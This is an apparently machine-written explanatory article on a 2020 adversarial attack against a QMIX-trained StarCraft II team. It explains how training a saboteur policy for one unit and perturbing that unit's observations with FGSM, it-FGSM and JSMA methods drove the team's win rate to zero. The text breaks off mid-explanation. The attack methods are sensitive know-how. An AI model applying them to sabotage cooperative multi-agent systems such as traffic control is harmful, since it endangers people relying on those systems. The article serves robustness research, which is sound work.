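# Perturbing one agent's observations to defeat cooperative StarCraft teams

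## The StarCraft battles, the QMIX team and the attacker's position

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a team of five units in the video game StarCraft II. Altering one unit's observations cut the team's win rate from about 99% to 0%. The attack first learns which of that unit's actions hurt the team most, then changes the unit's observations until its neural network selects those actions.

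The team was trained with cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Researchers have proposed such teams for traffic lights, self-driving cars and mobile-phone base stations. Lin and colleagues cite those uses as their reason for studying what happens when someone tampers with a single agent. They ran the test in a game, where losing a battle does no harm.

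### A battle on the 2s3z map

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark made up of small StarCraft II battles without the economy and army building of a full game. Each unit on the learning side is a separate agent that receives its own inputs and makes its own decisions. The game's built-in scripted AI commands the other side and sends its units to attack as soon as the battle begins.

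The original attack uses the map 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots face an identical force. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight hand to hand. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022) lists a Stalker with 80 health and 80 shield, and a Zealot with 100 health and 50 shield. Damage reduces the shield before health, and the shield regenerates if the unit avoids damage for a while. Zealots are strong against Stalkers, so it helps the team to keep enemy Zealots away from its own two Stalkers.

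At each time step, every living unit receives an observation, a list of numbers describing what it can see, and picks one action. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which rebuilds the benchmark without the StarCraft II engine, describes each item in the list. The first four entries show the directions in which the unit can move. The next entries give, for each enemy, a flag for whether the unit can attack it, its distance, relative position on two axes, health, shield and type. The entries for each teammate are the same, except that a visibility flag replaces the attack flag. The unit's own health, shield and type come last. Type takes two entries on this map, so the list has 4 + 40 + 32 + 4 = 80 numbers.

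An agent can see up to nine units of distance away, and anything farther away or dead appears as zeros in its observations. The agent therefore cannot tell whether a teammate has died or moved out of range, which matters when the attack makes a unit desert.

Each unit on 2s3z has eleven possible actions. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit, the number of actions is six plus the number of enemies: do nothing (for dead units only), stop, move in one of four directions, or attack a particular enemy. A unit can attack only within a range of six, so it may have to move closer to an enemy it can already see. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the learning side, so a unit deals no damage if its network never selects "attack".

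A battle ends when one army is destroyed or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. d4marl's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists a limit of 120 steps for 2s3z. In the SMAClite version, one step covers half a second of fighting, so 120 steps would last one minute. The win rate is the share of battles in which the team destroys every enemy within the limit.

During training the agents learn from a finer signal, the team reward. Every point of damage to an enemy earns one point, a kill earns 10 more and victory another 200. SMAC then scales the total so that a perfect battle comes to about 20:

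$$\text{team reward} = 20 \times \frac{D + 10K + 200V}{H + 10N + 200}$$

Here *D* is the damage done to enemy health and shields, *K* is the number of kills, and *V* is 1 for a victory and 0 otherwise. *H* is the enemy army's total starting health and shields, and *N* is its number of units. Michalski and colleagues note that the total can exceed 20 because the team can earn points again for damaging a shield that has regenerated. The formula doesn't include the team's own losses. All five agents receive the same total, regardless of which of them did the damage.

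### Learning what an action is worth

An agent in this family of methods learns a Q-value for each action it could take. The Q-value estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well from then on. Later rewards count for less. In the SMAC experiments, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a kill fifty steps away counts for about 60% as much as a kill now.

The network starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them from experience. Suppose an agent takes an action, receives reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s′*. A better estimate of what the action was worth is then

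$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value (γ is the 0.99) of the best action now available. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between the old estimate and this one. The agent also takes some actions at random while it learns, or it would never find out what the alternatives are worth. Once training is over the randomness stops, and the agent simply takes the available action with the highest Q-value.

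Partial observability and the shared reward complicate this for a StarCraft unit. A unit sees only a circle of the map, so quite different battles can look the same to it. A recurrent network helps because it carries a memory from one step to the next and bases its Q-values on the history as well as the latest observation. Under attack, a false observation affects the current decision and also enters the memory used for later ones. When the shared reward jumps, a Zealot's network has no direct way to determine whether the Zealot's blow or a Stalker's shot earned it. If the five agents learn separately, each must also learn while its teammates' behaviour keeps changing.

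### How QMIX builds a team

The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state of the map and every agent's observations. In battle, each agent has only its own observations and past actions. The algorithm must therefore learn something about the whole team that five units can each act on without communicating.

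Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced QMIX, which gives each agent a recurrent Q-network that takes in its observation and last action and outputs a Q-value for every action. A mixing network combines the Q-values of the five chosen actions into one value for the team, *Q*<sub>total</sub>. Training compares this value with the team reward and passes the correction back through the mixing network into the five agent networks. Further small networks take in the full state of the map and generate the mixing network's weights, so the way the Q-values combine can vary with the situation.

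One constraint holds the design together. The mixing network must never let *Q*<sub>total</sub> fall when an agent's own Q-value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{total}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX enforces this by taking the absolute value of the generated weights, so none are negative. As a result, if each agent chooses its own best action, those actions together form a best joint action for the team, a property that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in more general terms.

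In any combination of five actions, switching the first agent to the action with its highest Q-value either raises that agent's Q-value or leaves it unchanged. The other four Q-values stay the same, so *Q*<sub>total</sub> cannot fall. The same is true when each of the other agents switches in turn. Once every agent is taking its highest-valued action, *Q*<sub>total</sub> is at least as high as at the start. Since the starting combination was arbitrary, no combination has a higher *Q*<sub>total</sub>. Five agents with eleven actions each have 161,051 joint actions, but the constraint reduces the search to five separate comparisons of eleven numbers.

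A case with two agents shows what the mixing network adds. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this table of team rewards:

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 1 | 8 |

If each agent's Q-value is 0 for A and 1 for B, the mixing function *Q*<sub>1</sub> + *Q*<sub>2</sub> + 6*Q*<sub>1</sub>*Q*<sub>2</sub> reproduces all four entries, and over this range it never falls when either Q-value rises. Each agent compares its own two Q-values and picks B without needing to know what the other is doing, and the pair receives 8.

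VDN, an older method that adds the two Q-values, cannot reproduce the table, because addition would give both diagonals the same sum, and here the sums are 8 and 2. In one experiment, the first agent chose between this table and another in which every entry was 7. VDN estimated the 8 at only 6.51, so its agents settled for 7. QMIX learned the correct value, and its agents got the 8.

If the 0 in the table were a 2, agent 1's best action would depend on agent 2's simultaneous action: A if agent 2 takes A, B if agent 2 takes B. No mixing network that obeys QMIX's constraint can represent such a table exactly, although QMIX still finds the 8 in this case. Combat probably contains many situations of this kind, such as when two units should fire on the same enemy and it hardly matters which. The team value is therefore an approximation, good enough for choosing strong actions but less reliable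 for predicting what happens when an agent plays badly.

Rashid and colleagues describe how the QMIX team learned on the 2s3z map to have its Zealots block the enemy Zealots and then attack them, while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance. In the 2019 SMAC paper, QMIX reached a median win rate of 99% on this map, against 97% for VDN and 75% for agents that learned separately. But 2s3z is an easy map, in a group that Samvelyan and colleagues treat as sanity checks for new algorithms. A hand-written rule that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy, then the next nearest, won 90% of its battles there, so a team that wins none is doing far worse than a simple script. The maintainers of the benchmark's code repository, WhiRL's *SMAC*, warn that changes to StarCraft II have made the runs behind the 99% figure outdated and that results do not always carry over between versions of the game.

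QMIX uses its mixing network only during training. In battle, each unit acts on its own Q-values, and no other component checks its choice against the true state of the map. An attacker who can reorder one unit's Q-values so that a bad action ranks highest therefore controls what that unit does. In the table above, a single switch from B to A takes the pair from 8 to 1.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

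An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a neural network produces a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs with a faint pattern added, which a classifier then mislabels. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. The original attack is targeted. Each step has a target action, and the attack succeeds at that step only if the target action has the victim's highest Q-value after the alteration.

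"By a little" needs a measure. Write δ<sub>i</sub> for the change to the *i*-th feature of the observation. Two measures are common:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, while the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. The two norms can rank the same alterations in opposite orders. Lin and colleagues report that their victim's input has 96 features, each between −1 and 1. Shifting two of these features by 0.5 each gives an L1 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5. Shifting all 96 by 0.05 gives a larger L1 norm, 4.8, but a smaller L-infinity norm, 0.05. Whether an alteration counts as small therefore depends on which norm the experimenter limits, and attacks limited in different norms are hard to compare directly.

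The observation itself has 80 entries on this map. In the standard QMIX set-up, the agent's network also takes in its last action, which needs eleven entries, and a code for which of the five agents it is, which needs five. Together these make 96, the same as the figure here. Lin and colleagues do not itemise their features, but the match suggests that the input open to their attacker included the unit's previous action and identity as well as what it could see of the battlefield. A faulty or hijacked sensor would not ordinarily give access to the unit's previous action or identity.

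### What the attacker can reach

In the original attack, the attacker can alter only the observations of a single agent, the victim. Lin and colleagues fix the victim before the battle starts, and in their experiments it is one of the two Stalkers. They justify limiting the attack to one agent by analogy with distributed computer systems, where an intruder may get into one machine but not the others. The attack does not alter the enemy army, the rules of the game, the victim's weights or what the other four units observe.

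The four teammates keep the policies they learned in training. They still react to what they see, including the victim if it is in view, but they do not learn any further, so the team cannot adapt over many battles to an unreliable member. Fixing the teammates' behaviour also makes the attacker's task easier because they become part of the victim's environment, like the terrain or the enemy, and the search for harmful actions reduces to an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The assumption is fair, since systems in use often run with fixed weights, but it leaves open how a team would fare if it had trained with a saboteur.

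At every step of the battle, the attacker takes the victim's true observation, chooses a target action and replaces the observation with an altered one. The victim's own network then selects the action, so the attacker never directly commands the unit in the deployed attack. Lin and colleagues do set the victim's actions directly in some tests, but only as a reference point, to measure how much damage a given choice of target actions could do if every one succeeded.

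The attack's two steps require different amounts of access. The first step, learning which actions do the most harm, is black-box, so the attacker doesn't need to know any agent's weights. The attacker must still be able to query the agents and their environment, which in practice means running a great many battles with the real team, or a faithful copy of it, and recording the team reward. This is easy with a public benchmark but could be much harder with a working traffic system.

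Step two is white-box, because the attacker needs the weights of the victim's network to compute how each Q-value responds to each input feature. The attacker uses those responses to find an alteration that produces the target action. For an attacker without the weights, Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the responses from repeated queries, or training a replica of the victim and attacking that instead, but they tested neither. In the standard SMAC set-up, all five agents share one set of weights and are told apart only by an identity code added for that purpose. If the 2020 team followed that practice, as the count of 96 features suggests, an attacker with the victim's weights also had the weights of every other agent on the team.

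## Step one: learning which action hurts the team most

Before altering any observation, the attacker needs a target action for each step of the battle. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a sub-optimal action by one agent need not make the team fail. For example, a Stalker that pauses for half a second while its target is already dying barely hurts its team. The first half of the original attack therefore searches for the actions that hurt the team most.

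Low Q-values and team values in QMIX are a poor guide to which action hurts the team most, even for an attacker who can read them from the trained team. This is partly because of how training fits low values and partly because of what a Q-value means.

### How QMIX values bad joint actions

When the true team values break QMIX's constraint, training has to settle for an approximation. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Weighted QMIX* (2020), studied where the errors end up. They analysed an idealised QMIX that stores its values in a table and updates every joint action at every step. Each update computes what every joint action *u* should be worth in state *s*, then finds the closest table *q* that obeys the constraint:

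$$\min_{q} \sum_{u} \big(Q(s,u) - q(s,u)\big)^2$$

This is a projection, meaning the point in the allowed set nearest to a point outside it. The sum weights every joint action equally, so the errors fall wherever they add least to the sum.

In the simplest example in *Weighted QMIX*, two agents receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they choose different ones. One of the closest tables QMIX can represent has 1 for one matching pair and 1/3 for the other three joint actions. An attacker using this table could not tell the second matching pair, which is really worth 1, from the two mismatches, which are really worth 0.

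The top of the table is more reliable. An appendix to *Weighted QMIX* proves that if one joint action has a higher team value than every other, the idealised QMIX gives that action its exact value. The highest entry can move slightly up or down without breaking the constraint, so the projection would remove any error there. The proof gives no such guarantee for other joint actions, which are the ones a saboteur cares about. The QMIX variant in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the constraint so that the mixing network can learn any combination of the agents' values, but it loses the built-in guarantee that the agents' separate choices together form the team's best joint action.

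The errors can also change which of the victim's actions looks worst. Take a victim with three actions, a teammate with two, and these true team rewards:

| | Teammate takes A | Teammate takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Victim takes A | 10 | 8 |
| Victim takes B | 4 | 4 |
| Victim takes C | 6 | 0 |

The team does best when both agents play A. If the teammate plays A, the victim does the most harm by playing B, which leaves the team with a reward of 4. If the teammate plays B, the most harmful action is C. QMIX cannot represent both facts because the victim's network ranks B and C without receiving the teammate's current action as input.

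Ranking B above C means replacing the 4 and the 6 in the left column with 5 each, for a total squared error of 2. Ranking C above B means replacing the 4 and the 0 in the right column with 2 each, for an error of 8. The projection minimizes squared error, so it ranks B above C, and C gets the victim's lowest Q-value. An attacker who relies on that Q-value picks C. Since the competent teammate is playing A, the team gets 6, whereas B would have held it to 4.

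In a real training run, joint actions have different weights. Rashid and colleagues note that the weight of each depends on how often the agents took it while gathering experience. In the example, if the victim tried B and C equally often and the teammate played A more than four times as often as B, errors in the left column would count more than the others and the ranking would be correct. A competent team mostly plays good actions, so this weighting sometimes helps the attacker.

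The network sees few examples of bad play during training. In the usual SMAC set-up, the probability of a random action falls to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. An agent with ten available actions then tries any particular bad one about once in 200 steps, and two particular bad ones in a row about once in 40,000. A Stalker that sabotages its team for a whole battle soon reaches situations that hardly ever came up in training, so its Q-values there are extrapolations.

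### Why the lowest Q-value need not lead to the worst outcome

Even perfectly accurate Q-values would mislead this attacker, because they are calculated as if every agent, including the one that took the action, plays well afterward. The original attack controls the victim at every step, so the victim does not go back to playing well.

A small invented battle illustrates the difference. The victim, a Stalker, first attacks, stops or moves away, then either fights or stays out of the fight. The team receives its reward at the end, without discounting.

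| First action | Team reward if it then fights | Team reward if it then stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20 | 14 |
| Stop | 12 | 10 |
| Move away | 16 | 4 |

A Stalker that stops misses shots at an important moment and cannot make up for them later, but it stays near the front, where it still draws some enemy fire. Moving away hurts the team less than stopping if the Stalker comes back, since it can shoot from a distance, but far more if it never returns.

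The Q-value of each first action is the higher number in its row: 20 for attacking, 12 for stopping and 16 for moving away. An attacker who always picks the lowest Q-value makes the Stalker stop and then stay out, which leaves the team with 10. Moving away and then staying out would have left it with 4. To find that route, the attacker must compare the lower number in each row:

$$Q(a) = \max_{b} R(a,b) \qquad\qquad W(a) = \min_{b} R(a,b)$$

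Here *a* is the first action, *b* is the second, and *R* is the final team reward. *Q* is lowest for stopping, but *W*, the worst outcome still reachable, is lowest for moving away.

The tree follows an example in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Zhang, 2022), a later paper that trained attackers to strike at only a few steps of a battle. In their version, three actions have Q-values of 50, 49 and 48, and the action worth 49 can lead to a reward of −100. Hu and Zhang conclude that forcing the lowest-valued action minimises only an upper bound on the team's reward. The bound is what the team could still earn by playing perfectly afterwards, so it does not limit how low the reward can fall if the attack continues.

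If an attacker could act only once, the action with the lowest Q-value would be the right choice. The victim would then return to its normal policy, which is the assumption behind the Q-value, so the only remaining problem would be error in the estimate. The longer the attacker keeps control, the less well Q-values predict the outcome.

### The three rules that need no training

Lin and colleagues compared five rules for choosing the victim's action. The simplest picks an action at random. It needs no knowledge of the team and serves as a baseline, since the other rules are only worth using if the actions they choose do more damage.

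Local worst takes the action with the lowest Q-value in the victim's own network:

$$a_{\text{local}} = \arg\min_{a} Q_v(\tau_v, a)$$

where *v* is the victim and τ<sub>v</sub> is its history of observations and actions. This rule has both of the problems above. It also relies on numbers that were never meant to stand alone. Rashid and colleagues, describing the older method VDN, point out that an individual agent's value is strictly a "utility", because by itself it does not estimate an expected return. QMIX likewise trains only the combined team value against the reward. The individual values have to put the best action first, but the distance between a poor action and a terrible one has no fixed meaning outside the mixing network.

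QMIX worst is meant to avoid this problem by using the team value. The attacker checks each of the victim's actions and picks the one that gives the lowest *Q*<sub>total</sub>. This requires the mixing network and the full state of the map, but an attacker who had broken into one deployed unit would normally have neither.

The extra access should barely help the attacker. If the teammates' Q-values stay fixed while the attacker compares the victim's actions, the victim's Q-value is the only input to the mixing network that changes. QMIX's constraint prevents the team value from rising when that input falls, so the action with the victim's lowest Q-value also gives the lowest *Q*<sub>total</sub>. The two rules can differ only when several actions tie. An attacker can therefore find QMIX's estimate of the victim's worst action from the victim's network alone, because of the same constraint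 that lets five agents find their best joint action separately. That estimate is just as unreliable when the attacker also uses the mixing network.

### Optimised worst: training a saboteur

Optimised worst (OW) learns the harmful actions directly instead of deriving them from the team's values. Lin and colleagues train a separate policy that chooses the victim's actions to reduce the team reward.

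Because the four teammates keep their trained networks, their histories determine their actions, and the attacker can treat them as part of the environment. Write *u*<sub>−v</sub> for the teammates' actions and *a* for the victim's. The probabilities of the next state and the reward for the attacker are then

$$P_v(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a, u_{-v}) \qquad\qquad r_v(s,a) = -R(s, a, u_{-v})$$

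Strictly, the state *s* must now include the teammates' memories as well as the map, because memory affects how they respond. A learner without access to those memories faces a partially observable problem, as the original agents did.

The attacker looks for the policy π that minimises the expected discounted team reward:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, u_{-v,t})\Big], \qquad a_t \text{ chosen by } \pi$$

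To find it, Lin and colleagues use the same kind of squared-error loss that trains a Q-network to play well. For a batch of recorded steps *i* and an attacker's network with weights θ, it has the form

$$L_{\text{OW}}(\theta) = \sum_i \big(y_i - Q_{\text{adv}}(\tau_i, a_i; \theta)\big)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{adv}}(\tau'_i, a'; \theta^-)$$

where θ<sup>−</sup> is an older copy of the weights, held still for a while so that the target does not move with every update.

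The loss as Lin and colleagues print it leaves the sign of the reward *r* unstated. It has to be the negative of the team reward. With the team's own reward in that place, the same loss would train a helpful Stalker. Replacing *r* with −*R* and writing *W* for −*Q*<sub>adv</sub> gives the target

$$R + \gamma \min_{a'} W(\tau', a')$$

so the maximum in the team's learning rule becomes a minimum. This is the comparison that found the worst route in the small tree, now repeated over a whole battle. OW can accept an action that does little immediate damage if it leads to a position from which the victim can do more.

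OW also solves the shortage of examples. The attacker's policy controls the victim agent while it learns, so it trains on battles in which one agent works against its own team. These battles show what happens after a Stalker has been absent for thirty steps, which the team's own training rarely covered. The result is still only the most harmful policy that training found. Training a neural network this way doesn't guarantee reaching the true worst case, and a different run might find a more harmful policy.

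The SMAC reward ignores the team's own losses, so OW gains from getting a teammate killed only if the death reduces the damage the team deals later. Turning a win into a defeat removes the victory bonus, and the policy can then improve further by reducing the damage the team does before it loses. Among battles that are all lost, a lower team reward means the attacker did better on its objective, but the win rate stays the same.

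This step requires a full training run against the team. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) describes it as model-free, because the attacker learns from battles without modeling the environment, and calls the need to train such a policy impractical. The policy is also specific to one victim, so an attacker who moves to another unit or faces a retrained team has to train again. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raises this limitation for attacks of this kind in general. Neither the initial training nor the retraining is much of an obstacle on a free benchmark with short battles.

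### OWR: a penalty on target actions that are hard to induce

OW chooses an action as if the victim were certain to take it. In the deployed attack, the attacker must first alter the victim's observation so that the victim's own network ranks that action highest. This may take only a slight change if the action is already near the top, but an action far down the ranking may need a large change or be impossible to induce. An action that the attacker can induce every time can therefore be more useful than a slightly more harmful one that usually fails.

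OWR, the fifth rule, adds a penalty for this:

$$L_{\text{OWR}}(\theta) = \sum_i \Big[\big(y_i - Q_{\text{adv}}(\tau_i, a_i; \theta)\big)^2 + \lambda d_i^2\Big]$$

*d* is the distance between the target action and the one the victim would have taken, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. With λ at zero, OWR is the same as OW. Squaring *d* keeps the penalty small for actions close to the victim's choice and makes it large for distant ones.

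Suppose the victim's Q-values are 9.0 for attacking, 8.6 for moving north and 5.0 for stopping. The attacker estimates that the team would lose 7.5 points if the victim stopped and 7.0 if it moved north. OW picks stopping because it does the most damage. OWR is meant to pick moving north, which does half a point less damage but is a much easier target because its Q-value is only 0.4 below that of attacking, compared with 4.0 for stopping.

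Whether the printed loss can produce this behaviour depends on which network *d* comes from, which Lin and colleagues do not specify. It is presumably the victim's network, since that is the one the attacker has to fool. The victim's weights are frozen, so the attacker's network can affect *d* only through its choice of action. Because that choice is discrete, the gradient of the penalty is zero except at the points where the choice switches, where it is undefined. For example, if a small change in θ raises the attacker's value for stopping from 7.50 to 7.51, the target action is still stopping, *d* is still 4.0 and the penalty is still 16λ. Training by gradient descent would add 16λ to the reported loss but produce the same weights as OW.

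If *d* comes from the attacker's own network, the penalty does pass a gradient, which pushes the attacker's values for the harmful action and the victim's normal action closer together. The attacker would then underestimate the gain from sabotage, and this underestimate would have no direct connection to how easily the victim can be fooled.

One simple way to get the intended effect is for the attacker to output a probability for each action and incur the average penalty, which changes smoothly with the weights. Another is to put the penalty in the reward, as −*R* − λ*d*². The attacker's network would then learn the penalty as a consequence of its action, without needing a gradient through the choice. In the example, with λ at 0.1, stopping would score 7.5 − 1.6 = 5.9 and moving north about 6.98, so the attacker would switch to moving north. Hu and Zhang also put their penalty in the reward,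 but theirs is a fixed amount for each step at which the victim departs from its normal action.

Lin and colleagues may have implemented one of these versions and printed a shortened formula, but their paper doesn't link to code that would confirm this.

### How much damage each rule does

To compare the rules without the complication of fooling a network, Lin and colleagues used direct control, setting the victim's action outright at every step. They played 500 battles on 2s3z with each rule:

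| How the victim acts | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normally, with no attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| QMIX worst | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Local worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| OW | 9.39 | 0% |
| OWR | 9.35 | 0% |

A Stalker that acts at random, with no training or knowledge of its team, lowers the win rate from 99.8% to 3.4%. Choosing the action with the lowest Q-value lowers it to 1.0%, and training a saboteur lowers it to 0%. Random actions account for about 97% of the total fall in win rate and about 84% of the fall in team reward.

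The team's 0% win rate under the original attack is therefore weak evidence for the value of learning the worst action. Most of the collapse comes from losing a useful Stalker, and almost any way of losing it has a similar effect. On this map, a better rule could also lower the 3.4% win rate by at most 3.4 points. Learning could matter much more on a map where the team can survive one erratic member, or for an attacker who can interfere at only a few steps, as Hu and Zhang's later experiments suggest.

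The reward gives a finer comparison. On 2s3z a perfect battle earns 1,020 raw points, scaled to a team reward of 20, so each point of reward is worth 51 raw points. With OW the team never wins and averages a reward of 9.39, or about 479 raw points per battle. With random actions the team wins 3.4% of battles, earning about 20 in each, and averages roughly 10.8 in the rest, or 550 raw points. In battles the team loses either way, the trained saboteur therefore prevents about 70 more raw points of damage and kills than random actions do, which is a measurable gain from learning but less than half of what it takes to kill one Zealot.

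Some of the smaller gaps may be chance. The team won 17 of 500 games under random actions and none under OW, a gap too large to be chance. It won five under local worst. If local worst and OW were equally effective, five wins would all fall on the same side about one time in sixteen, so the win rates alone do not establish that OW is better. The team's true win rate under OW could also be above zero, since 0 wins in 500 games is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

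As the constraint on the mixing network would suggest, QMIX worst and local worst give almost the same win rate, with a difference of about two battles. The 1.41% figure cannot come from exactly 500 battles, where each win adds 0.2 points, but it could come from seven wins in 497. The paper also gives two win rates for the unattacked team, 98.9% in the abstract and 99.8% in this comparison. Both discrepancies are negligible compared with the drop in win rate, which is more than 95 points.

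OW and OWR are even closer, at 9.39 and 9.35. This would happen if the penalty had no effect on training, or if it worked but the map offered many harmful actions close to the victim's preferred action. Direct control cannot distinguish these explanations because it makes every action equally easy to induce, which removes the difficulty OWR was designed to address.

The random result also matters when the attacker can only alter the victim's observations. An alteration can fail to produce the target action and still make the victim choose something other than its best action. On this map, frequent misses of this kind might hurt the team nearly as much as hits would, provided the wrong actions were as disruptive as random ones.

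## Step two: changing the observation until the victim takes that action

Once the attacker has a target action, it must find a false observation that makes the victim's network rank that action highest. A single learned policy could do both jobs by producing the false observation directly, but on 2s3z it would have to choose 96 numbers at every step, whereas a policy that only picks a target action chooses among eleven options. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this smaller action space as the advantage of PA-AD, another attack that learns a target action before perturbing the input.

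The search for the false observation uses gradients. The gradient of a Q-value with respect to a feature is how fast the Q-value changes as the feature increases.

### Pushing the victim off its best action

The cheapest gradient method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. It starts from a loss *J* that is high when the network gives the wrong answer, and moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

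$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

A Q-network needs a small adjustment first. Its output is a definite action, which a tiny change to the input usually leaves as it was, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got around this by converting the Q-values into probabilities while computing the attack:

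$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}} \qquad\qquad J = -\log p(a_{\text{best}})$$

Raising *J* makes the victim's preferred action less probable. In many of Huang and colleagues' tests of this method on agents that played Atari games, an ε of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more.

Those Atari agents took in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, while the StarCraft victim takes in 96. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that if a unit in the network adds up *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, FGSM can shift its total by ε*mn*, so the shift grows with the number of inputs. With ε at 0.01 and *m* at 0.1, the shift is about 28 for the Atari input and about 0.1 for the StarCraft input. This exaggerates the difference, because networks with many inputs tend to have smaller weights, but an attacker with few features generally has to change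 each of them more.

When Lin and colleagues used FGSM to perturb their Stalker's observations, the team still won 28.7% of its battles. It had won only 3.4% when they controlled the Stalker directly and made it act at random. So steering the victim away from its best action is not the same as making it act at random.

One likely reason is that FGSM does not control which action replaces the best one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe the same weakness in image attacks in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, where an untargeted method may only make a classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Similarly, a Stalker may shoot at a different Zealot, which is the wrong choice but may hurt the team very little. The victim may also still take the best action, because FGSM takes only one step of fixed size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016)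 notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

### Aiming at a particular action

Kurakin and colleagues improved FGSM in two ways. They replaced the single step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time, and they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, single-step FGSM roughly halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest ε, and raising ε reduced accuracy little further until ε became very large. The iterated, targeted version made the classifier mislabel most images even when ε was fairly small.

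Lin and colleagues adapted this method to Q-values and called it it-FGSM. Each small step α raises the Q-value of the target action *t*:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x Q_t(x_n)\big)\Big)$$

The clip function keeps each feature within ε of its true value. With local-worst targets, it-FGSM closely follows the image attack, but targets the lowest-valued action instead of the least likely class.

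This combination was the best of the FGSM variants, reducing the team reward to 11.63 and the win rate to 7.33%. A Stalker acting at random had done more damage. OW targets were more harmful under direct control, but they did not help here because it-FGSM induced them less often.

Part of the trouble may lie in what it-FGSM climbs. Kurakin and colleagues raise the log-probability of the target class. For probabilities computed from Q-values as above, that gradient would be

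$$\nabla_x \log p(t) = \nabla_x Q_t - \sum_a p(a)\,\nabla_x Q_a$$

The subtracted term is the average change in Q-value across all the actions, so a feature counts only to the extent that it favours the target over the others. It-FGSM, as Lin and colleagues describe it, omits this term. Suppose that increasing some feature raises the target's Q-value at a rate of 0.6 and the leading action's at 0.7. It-FGSM would increase the feature even though this puts the target further behind the leading action.

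### Why one feature is seldom enough

Features of this kind are common in the StarCraft network. Lin and colleagues plotted the gradients of the victim's available actions against all 96 features and found that changing a feature often moved every Q-value in the same direction. The victim's own health had the largest gradients, which makes sense because a healthier Stalker's team should earn more whichever action the Stalker takes next. The victim's choice depends only on the differences between Q-values, so raising them all equally doesn't change it.

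An image classifier's final probabilities add up to one, so raising one of them must lower others. Q-values have no such constraint.

An experiment in *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a less predictable version of the benchmark, suggests how large the shared part of a Q-value can be. The experiment hid every feature of the observations and the map, then predicted a trained QMIX team's joint Q-values from the time step alone. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5–10% of the average Q-value. These values were for the whole team, so the result is only indirect evidence about one unit's eleven Q-values. It is consistent, though, with the stage of the battle setting most of the value and differences between actions accounting for a small remainder.

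To work on the differences, Lin and colleagues turned to the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The Jacobian is a table of the gradients of every output with respect to every input. JSMA uses it to give each input feature a saliency score. In the simplest version, a feature gets a positive score only if increasing it raises the target output and lowers the sum of the other outputs.

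Few features pass that test, even in images. The 2015 paper encountered this problem with handwritten digits and solved it by scoring pixels in pairs, so that one pixel could compensate for the other's flaw. The method raised each chosen pixel to full intensity in one step. It produced the intended wrong digit in 97.1% of cases, changing an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded. A separate version that darkened pixels succeeded in 64.7% of cases.

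Lin and colleagues took this pairwise scoring from the 2015 paper. They added a single search that covers both increases and decreases, and a step size that grows when the search fails.

### The d-JSMA procedure

Take a target action *t* and two features, *i* and *j*. Two sums describe what happens when both features increase together:

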